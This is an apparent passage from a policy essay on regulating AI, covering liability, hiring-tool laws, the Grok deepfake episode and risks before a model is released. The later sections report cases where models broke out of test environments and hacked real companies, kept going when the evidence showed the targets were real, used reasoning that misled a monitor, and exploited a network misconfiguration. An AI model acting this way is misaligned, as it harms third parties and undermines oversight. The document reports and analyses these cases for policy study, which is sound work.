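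A chatbot company facing claims of a few million dollars each can pay them in full, so the limit on its worth doesn't matter. Liability can therefore work well for everyday harms that victims can trace. It works worst for catastrophes, especially when the developer is small. In the example, a developer worth $500 billion would have ten times as much to lose, enough to justify the safeguard if claims were certain to succeed. This calculation considers only money, but the people who run a company may also care about their reputations, and they would have to live through the catastrophe too.

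Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, because insurers have a reason to check their customers' safeguards, but no insurer could pay out $1 trillion. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests making companies pay for uninsurable risks in advance, through extra damages in smaller cases. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and did $10 million of damage, a court could add a sum that reflected how much worse the accident might have been.

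This depends on smaller harms of the same kind reaching court before the catastrophe happens. That is plausible for AI agents, which have already broken out of their test environments, but less so for biological weapons, where the first successful attack could be the catastrophe. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, which would allow less than $100 million in this example.

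### Misuse and harms that nobody can trace

A victim's claim against an AI company is harder to win when a criminal used the company's model to cause the harm. American courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation unless the company should have foreseen it and had a duty to guard against it. Under the EU directive, a third party's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective. A model that finds software flaws for a criminal may be working exactly as it does for a security team. The victim would have a better claim by arguing that the model's safeguards were too easy to bypass, but the court would then have to decide how strong they should have been.

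The criminal is liable but may be in another country or have no money, and the victim often can't identify the AI company. Someone who loses money to a phishing email can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a person did. After an epidemic, investigators might find the laboratory where it began but never learn which chatbot had helped.

Even when everyone knows which product a victim used, the product's effect may show up only in statistics. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users would have died by suicide in a given year anyway, and the chatbot raises the number to 130. It has caused 30 deaths, but if nothing distinguishes them from the others, the chance that it caused any particular death is 30 in 130, or 23%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so every family would lose and the company would pay nothing. If the chatbot instead raised the number to 250, the chance would be 60%. All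 250 families could win, and the company would then pay for 100 deaths it didn't cause. Chat logs can separate some of these cases from the rest, so access to them is very important to families.

A biased hiring tool creates the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A rejected woman can't tell whether she would have got an interview if the tool were fair, and her loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Applicants can sue together, but someone first has to notice the pattern. A regulator that can demand the employer's records on all applicants doesn't have to wait for one of them to suspect bias.

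## Rules on particular uses of AI

Some laws apply when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as choosing job applicants or altering a photograph, regardless of the model's size. A regulator can demand an employer's hiring records only if a law of this kind governs how employers use hiring tools.

### The case for regulating uses

Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments should regulate AI as they have usually regulated computers, by what people do with it. He wrote the essay for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit if the law left developers alone. He mainly compares AI to a hammer. Someone who attacks another person with a hammer goes to prison, but no special law dictates how to make hammers. Legislators likewise regulated the people and companies that used the technical protocols behind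 email and the web, not the protocols themselves.

Perault adds that laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection contain no exception for AI. He would rather train prosecutors to enforce those laws than write rules on model development, which he thinks would favour large companies with plenty of lawyers.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2024) that a model's creator can't ensure that nobody misuses it, any more than the maker of a word processor could. He would regulate AI in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) extends the point to AI agents, questioning whether anyone could certify how an agent will behave with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

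Regulators have already used existing law against at least one hiring tool. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. The case began when a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. Most biased tools are harder to detect because they don't follow a rule simple enough for one person to expose.

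Existing law also had gaps. Perault argued in January 2025 that the law should punish harms such as sharing intimate images without consent, whatever tool the culprit uses. But the United States then had no federal offence of sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult, and Congress had to create one.

The hammer comparison is also weak because a hammer's maker has no contact with it after the sale, whereas a chatbot company runs every conversation on its own machines and can refuse a request. Governments also regulate how companies make some tools, such as cars and explosives, because waiting for misuse or a fatal fault would allow too much harm.

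### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses outright. The bans, in force since February 2025, include scraping faces from the web to build a recognition database, predicting that someone will commit a crime from their personality profile alone, and using AI to infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine for breaking them is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than double the maximum for developers of general-purpose models.

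A much larger group of uses is lawful but "high-risk". Some involve AI used as a safety component in a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside safety assessment. The others are on a list that includes hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and border control. A tool for a listed use can be exempt from the duties if it does only a minor task, such as sorting documents by type, but not if it profiles people. A program that ranks job applicants therefore counts as high-risk.

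The Act splits the duties between the provider, which in the hiring case is the software company, and the deployer, which is the employer.

| When | Software company (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, checks the training data, writes instructions, makes human oversight possible and certifies that the tool complies | Appoints trained people to oversee the tool |
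| During use | Monitors how the tool performs, corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Follows the instructions, keeps logs for at least six months and tells applicants about the tool |
| After a decision | Cooperates with regulators | Explains the tool's role to a rejected applicant who asks |

The provider has the heaviest duties because one software company may supply thousands of employers. The provider can usually certify its own hiring tool without an outside inspector.

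An employer can become a provider by accident. If it sets up a general-purpose chatbot not sold for recruitment to rank CVs, it has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, and the provider's duties pass to the employer. This closes a loophole, but a small firm that pastes CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to know that it now needs a risk management system.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for hiring tools and every other use on the list to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Until December 2027, a European job applicant who suspects bias has to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

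### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 36% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool without violating that law, though the employer might still face a discrimination claim.

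The ratio can also hide bias. For a tool that only scores applicants, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In the earlier example, where men's scores average a fifth of a standard deviation higher than women's, about 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, a reassuring ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is about 0.66, but the audit doesn't show this.

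Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The other 373 or so employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law largely lets employers decide whether it covers them. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Two employers could use the same program, and only the one that gives it more weight would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

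Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it. *Null Compliance* calculates that ignoring the law for a year would cost at most $547,500, assuming one violation a day, whereas a published audit might help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

The city did little to find offenders. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When auditors phoned the city's hotline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential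 problems at the same companies.

Those 32 companies had all published audits, so they were probably among the more careful employers. The review couldn't detect companies that used a tool and published nothing.

Sources disagree on whether the agency can investigate without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says it can't, but *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely tries it. The agency agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to research why it received so few. Since applicants rarely know that a tool rejected them, a system that waits for complaints will probably keep missing most violations.

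### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems' impact and manage the risks. Businesses objected to the burden, and the AI company xAI sued. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect, with large majorities of legislators in favor. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both versions, told CBS News (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's delay and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws among the pressures for change.

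Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public services. It covers any tool that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, a much broader test than New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the impact assessments and risk management duties. Instead, a company must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

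The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the tool. This review could greatly help an applicant whom the tool rejected because it misread her CV, but it does much less about bias against a whole group. A reviewer who sees one woman's application may find the rejection reasonable, and only a comparison of all the applicants would show that the tool favours men. The 2024 law's impact assessments would have been the natural place for that comparison.

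Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that individuals can't sue under it and that many industries likely to use these tools are exempt. Victims can still sue under discrimination law, and courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault.

Enforcement may be light at first. In October 2026 the attorney general's office published draft rules and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. A federal court order from the xAI case could also delay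 enforcement, because it covers any replacement law. As of 20 November the January start date had not changed, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's rules on automated decisions start the same day.

### Grok and sexual deepfakes

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often did so and replied publicly with the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in swimwear, so not all of these would have been illegal.

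X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January and said a few days later that it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Reporters could still get such images from the separate Grok app for some time afterwards. Indonesia and Malaysia had meanwhile blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the EU and California had begun investigations.

The law can intervene when someone makes the image, when a company offers the tool, or when the image spreads.

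| Stage | Example | Whom it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the image | British offence, in force since February 2026 | Anyone who makes or requests a fake of an adult, even without sharing it | Makers whom nobody identifies |
| Offering the tool | EU ban, in force since December 2026 | Sellers of "nudify" apps, and of image generators without reasonable safeguards | Copies that people run on their own computers |
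| Spreading the result | US Take It Down Act of 2025 | People who share a fake, and platforms that leave it up | Images that the victim never finds |

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or fake. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

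Removal helps a victim whose picture would otherwise stay online for years. But the victim has to find the image first, and other people can download it within minutes. The Act is also hard to apply to Grok, because it targets the person who publishes an image, and in this case a user requested the picture but Grok posted it. Making a fake of an adult and keeping it private isn't an offence under the Act.

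Britain's offence of making or requesting an image applies earlier, but police would have to identify each user. They could feasibly do so when X holds the account records, but hardly for hundreds of thousands of people at once. An EU directive on violence against women is narrower. By June 2027, member states must criminalise making a sexual deepfake, but only if the maker then shares it publicly.

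Acting against the tool was the quickest way to stop the Grok images, because one company could change one filter. In January, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It is examining whether X did this before adding Grok's features in the EU. Legislators then amended the AI Act in 2026 to ban systems made to produce child abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent such images.

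The second half of that ban requires the makers of general image generators to build in safeguards before anyone misuses their tools, which goes well beyond punishing a use. Regulators can enforce it without waiting for a victim to complain.

Some proposals for regulating uses would have missed this case. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues suggest sorting applications into two tiers. High-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis, would need audits in real use and a human expert involved in decisions. Lower-risk ones, in which they include image generation, would need only warnings and information for users. A warning to users would not protect the victim of a sexual deepfake, because the user is the offender.

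### Services offered to the public in China

China's rules apply mainly when a company offers AI to the public. The 2023 measures on generative AI cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China, but exempt research and internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. It is also responsible for what the service produces and must keep out content that the government considers politically harmful.

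Separate rules on synthetic media have applied since January 2023. A service that edits faces or voices must prompt its users to get consent from the person whose face or voice they are editing. Since September 2025, services must also label AI-generated content.

A regulator can find a public AI service much more easily than a private use, and can refuse to let the service launch. A Chinese version of Grok would have been a clear target. China's generative AI measures would not cover an employer that builds a hiring tool for its own staff to use, or a developer that runs an unreleased agent inside the company, because neither is offering a public service.

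### Too many decisions, too many deployers

HB 1709, the unsuccessful Texas bill, shows how broadly a law on AI uses can apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan blame its definition of a decision, which included the smaller steps leading to a final choice as well as the choice itself. Under that definition, posting a vacancy on social media might have required an impact assessment, and they think using a chatbot to help draft the job description could have too. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed the same basic framework.

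Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such laws to slow the spread of useful AI. Deployers would have to answer technical questions that even AI researchers find hard, so some would avoid AI, and others would leave every decision about it to senior managers. New technologies tend to bring the largest gains when many people are free to experiment with them.

Better drafting can solve some of this. Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), excludes advertising and search from the decisions it covers, as well as tools used only to draft or summarise administrative material for human review. It also exempts a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. A chatbot company can therefore stay outside the law by adding a sentence to its terms, but an employer that sets the chatbot up to choose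 applicants seems to lose the exemption.

Even under narrower definitions, regulators can have too many employers to inspect. Suppose a city has 50,000 employers with hiring tools and 20 inspectors, each of whom can examine 50 employers a year. Each employer would be inspected once every 50 years on average. If those employers bought their tools from 100 software companies, the same inspectors could examine every company each year and still have time for 900 employers. The EU's division of duties allows inspections of software companies, but New York's law binds only employers. Most of those employers lease their tools, and their auditors often can't see the training data.

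Inspecting suppliers would still miss bias that comes from how an employer uses the scores, so regulators need to check at least a sample of employers. Requiring employers to file their audits in one public register would help too. New York has no such register, so the students had to search hundreds of websites.

### Dangers that users cannot see

Ball and Ramakrishnan's stronger objection is about the most capable models. If a model has learned to deceive people, it learned this during training, and the company that later uses it has little chance of noticing. A law that requires a company to use its AI agent responsibly offers little protection if the agent is trying to defraud or blackmail that company.

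The EU and Colorado both rely on human oversight, which is a limited defence against an AI agent that behaves well only while somebody is watching. A trained recruiter can spot a strange ranking but not this behaviour, which takes specialists with access to the model and many tests to detect. Legislators also have to name the risky uses in advance, which is difficult when models keep gaining new abilities.

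For frontier models, Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a company rather than turn first to rules on uses, though they don't reject such rules altogether. Their argument is persuasive for rogue agents but weak for hiring, where the employer's own choices can create bias that nobody at the developer would see.

### When one act is too many

Punishing harmful uses works best when the harm accumulates through many small incidents. Suppose the police shut down a deepfake site that would have had 100,000 victims after its hundredth. The shutdown comes too late for those hundred people but prevents 99.9% of the harm. If someone releases a contagious pathogen, however, an arrest the next day prevents almost none of the harm.

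Regulators also learn what to forbid when harms recur. New York's law failed in ways that researchers could measure within months, and the EU changed its law within a year of the Grok episode. Legislators have no earlier cases to learn from when a catastrophe may happen only once.

Deterrence is also weaker. A state can discourage a crime by raising the penalty or the chance of getting caught. Mass murder already carries the heaviest penalty a country has, and some attackers expect to die, so making it a separate crime to use AI in the attack would add very little deterrence.

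Laws against biological weapons make preparing an attack a crime, so the police can act before it happens, but only if somebody notices the preparations. An employer that uses a hiring tool is easy to find, keeps records and mostly wants to obey the law. A person planning an attack won't publish an audit or notify a regulator, so the first warning has to come from a company whose help they need, such as the one that runs the AI model or the one that sells them DNA.

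## Risks that arise before release

A frontier model can harm outsiders before its developer offers it to anyone. Controls on chips and data mostly apply before training starts, and release reviews, product law and rules on uses mostly apply only once someone outside the company gets the model. In between, the developer tests the model, and its staff often begin using it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025).

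A model can be more dangerous before release than after. Testers switch off safeguards to find out what it can do, employees may let it work on the company's own code, and few people outside the company know it exists.

### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three break-ins by Claude models, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth in September.

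All four happened in hacking tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic gave Claude a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve secret information from another machine. It told Claude that this was a simulation with no internet access, but did not say which systems were off limits. But the test machines were connected to the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

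| Model | What it broke into | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company, after publishing malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | A company unconnected with the test | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
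| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | Not yet studied in depth; it had tried and failed to abort the task |

The earliest break-in happened in January 2026 and the others from April onwards, but Anthropic did not start looking for them until 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, identified three incidents the next day, and told Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. It found the January break-in only in August, while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

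For up to seven months, nobody knew, including Anthropic. A duty to report incidents would not have helped during that time, because Anthropic could not have reported what it had not noticed.

Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies after guessing login details that it treated as part of the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The same month, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it improved its defences (Lorica, 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*).

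### Accident or misbehaviour?

Anthropic first viewed the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The models believed they were attacking a simulation because Anthropic had told them so.

In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement because it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning, which further experiments cast doubt on. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 test from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

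Anthropic concluded that the models showed biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. It found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the test. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually carried on when researchers repeated that part of the run.

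In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the problem was.

A properly sealed network would have prevented all four break-ins, but it would not have removed the models' faults, and many customers give agents internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute also did this in a separate test, during which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). METR is now investigating the four break-ins, which matters because nearly all the published evidence about them comes from Anthropic.

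### The EU's research exemption

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but has two research exemptions. The first covers models and systems that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. The second covers research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service. The second matters more here because Anthropic regularly runs these tests before releasing a model.

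Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports him, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*).

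An unnamed European Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison weakens the Commission's position, because safety rules for such laboratories apply before anything escapes. On the official's reading, if two developers were equally careless but only one developer's model escaped, the Act would apply only to that developer. Scannell also thinks it is a stretch to say that a developer has put an escaped agent into service.

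The Commission also gave Soares a better answer, which was that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. A developer that sells a model in the EU would then have to show that it had managed the risks during development too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice, which takes the same approach. But the wording of the exemption still counts against this argument, and the argument doesn't cover models that are never sold, which may include Anthropic's internal research model.

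A third possibility is an exception to the exemption. Testing "in real world conditions" remains subject to the Act, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This exception fits a planned trial on the open internet much better than a test that was meant to be sealed.

The EU AI Act may treat ordinary internal use more strictly than testing. Pistillo points out that the Act covers a developer that puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union", which could include a tool for staff in its European offices. Commission guidelines also list use in internal processes as one way of placing a general-purpose model on the market. But the Act's preamble excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights.

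Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, partly by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats small, controlled experiments more leniently than product development. By this standard, a model built only to study deception would be exempt, but one that helps engineers improve the company's next product would not. The Act might therefore cover an engineer's use of an unreleased model to write code in Dublin, but not a test in which the same model breaks into a company's systems.

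### Where the EU's inquiries stand

The Commission's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. One topic is whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It also wants to know whether the break-ins hit any organisations based in the EU. The OpenAI case affected customers in the EU, so the official's theory fits it more easily than the Anthropic case.

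The Commission has said that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an earlier escape, in May. This suggests the Commission thinks the Act covers at least some incidents during testing.

If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine the company. Its power to restrict or recall a model is less useful, because a model that was never on the market can't be recalled from it. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that a company could also claim it had shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify other measures they may require, such as cutting off internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

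### Internal use under American state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They must also send the state a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

Large developers will face broadly similar duties in New York and Illinois. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, much sooner than California does. Illinois's yearly audit could check whether a company follows its own rules on internal use, which outsiders cannot otherwise see.

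None of this would have done much about the four break-ins, which were far too small to count as catastrophes under these laws. Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to report any of them, since it found no concealment and described no injuries.

More general laws may apply instead. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Hacking laws can apply whether or not a model has been released, but they usually require that someone knowingly broke in, and no person chose the target in this case.

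### Stolen weights

A thief who copies an unreleased model's weights can run the model without the classifiers and monitoring on the developer's servers, and can remove its trained refusals by fine-tuning. If the developer was holding the model back so that defenders could fix their software first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the theft ends the defenders' head start.

A model's weights can be copied quickly. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters stored at one byte each, takes up 671 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could move it in about an hour and a half. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take more than six days, which gives security staff a chance to notice. The limit would hardly affect a chatbot's replies, because text takes up very little space, but it offers less protection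 against an employee who can carry the weights out on a disk.

If a foreign intelligence service stole a model that is excellent at hacking, the laws in California and Illinois would not require the developer to tell the state until somebody was hurt. An earlier, confidential report would let the government warn the people who run power grids and hospitals before anyone is hurt.

### Models that help build their successors

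Developers use their best models to write code, run experiments and train the next generation. Pistillo notes that Anthropic uses existing Claude models this way, and that OpenAI aims to build "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

One worry is that automated research could make models much more capable within months, so a yearly audit or legislative review would always cover an older generation. The other is that people check less of the work. In Anthropic's widest search for break-ins, a first scan of about 481 million records of model activity flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each flagged record would have needed about 90 working years.

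A model that monitors another model can be misled by that model's reasoning. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It missed the Mythos 5 break-in, the most serious of those studied in depth, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Other monitors caught that break-in, including one that blocks actions as they happen. But a fault that misleads both a model and its monitor could pass unnoticed into the models they help to build.

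### A proposal for standing examiners

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would close much of the gap by counting internal use as deployment. It would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

The federal government would set minimum standards for these developers' safety frameworks, instead of letting each company decide what is safe enough. The standards would cover loss of control, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and biological and other weapons. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or internal use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

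A dedicated team would examine each developer's safety practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest American banks. Every quarter, and within four business days of a major change, developers would also file confidential reports on how far they had automated their research. The reports would include, for example, the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research and the share of the results that a person checks.

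Examiners would probably have done more about the break-ins than the quarterly reports would have. They could have asked Anthropic to prove that its test machines were offline, which is much easier to establish than whether a model is trustworthy. They would have been unlikely to find the break-ins by reading records. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, so an examiner who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. It makes more sense for examiners to inspect a developer's monitoring than to repeat it.

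The banking comparison also shows how examiners can fail. Federal Reserve staff identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but didn't make the bank fix them in time. Examiners' access to a company is of limited use unless they can also insist on changes.

METR's investigation resembles a private version of this arrangement. Anthropic has given METR wide access to records and let employees share confidential information with it. But the agreement lasts only eight weeks unless both sides extend it, and no law requires other developers to accept anything similar.

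### Secrecy, cost and undefined terms

Under the blueprint, outsiders would see only summaries of each report's safety and oversight section and combined industry figures. Lorica accepts that publishing details of an incident could help attackers. A spy could also learn from the reports which company was furthest ahead. But after the dispute over the unpublished federal framework for testing models, people have reason to doubt a regulator whose evidence they can't see. Publishing the number and type of incidents, without technical details, would meet much of the public's need at little risk.

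Cost is a smaller problem than staffing. If the government placed 20 examiners at each of ten developers, at $400,000 per examiner per year including overheads, it would spend $80 million a year. That is eight times the budget of the federal testing centre but less than the cost of training one leading model. Finding 200 qualified people would be harder, because the developers are trying to hire the same people. The EU began enforcing its rules in August with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

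Private inspectors could help, but Lorica notes that credit rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities when the issuing banks were paying their fees. ARI would route inspection fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an inspector's income could come from one developer, and permanently keep government examiners.

The vaguest terms concern automated research. Some politicians want to ban "recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves the process of building AI. Lorica asks whether that would include using a coding agent to improve a training program, or letting the agent run experiments and pick the best results. Most developers already do something similar, so a broad ban would stop ordinary work, but a ban narrow enough to avoid this might have no effect.

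A reporting rule can use a looser definition than a ban can, because a company with a borderline case would only have to file some paperwork, not give up a whole line of research. Even so, a developer could make its research look less autonomous by having an employee click "approve" on every experiment. ARI would address this by asking whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge each result, and whether they can intervene before the company uses it. On-site examiners could observe how reviewers work, which a quarterly figure would not show.

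## Open and modified models, and who answers for them

An examiner can inspect a developer's servers and monitoring only while the model stays on those servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer control who uses the model or how.

A company that runs its own model can read conversations, screen requests with classifiers, close accounts and switch the model off, but it can do none of this to copies other people have downloaded. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. A little fine-tuning removes the model's trained refusals, as with stolen weights, though filtering the training data can give more lasting protection.

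### Why people want open models

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, which is also one of its attractions. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost the model at once. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't face that risk, and a hospital that does the same can keep its patient records on site.

Open models also reach people whom commercial developers neglect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, says the best open-weight model costs 60% as much as the leading closed model.

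Access to the weights can also help with safety. Williams and colleagues point out that a firm with the weights may be better able to find and fix problems in its modified version than one that fine-tunes a model over the internet. But a developer can publish weights without fully disclosing the training data. Mozilla looked at 16 notable releases, and none disclosed its data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

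### How far behind they are

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so they matter more for safety than they would if they were years behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

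The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, scored about as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

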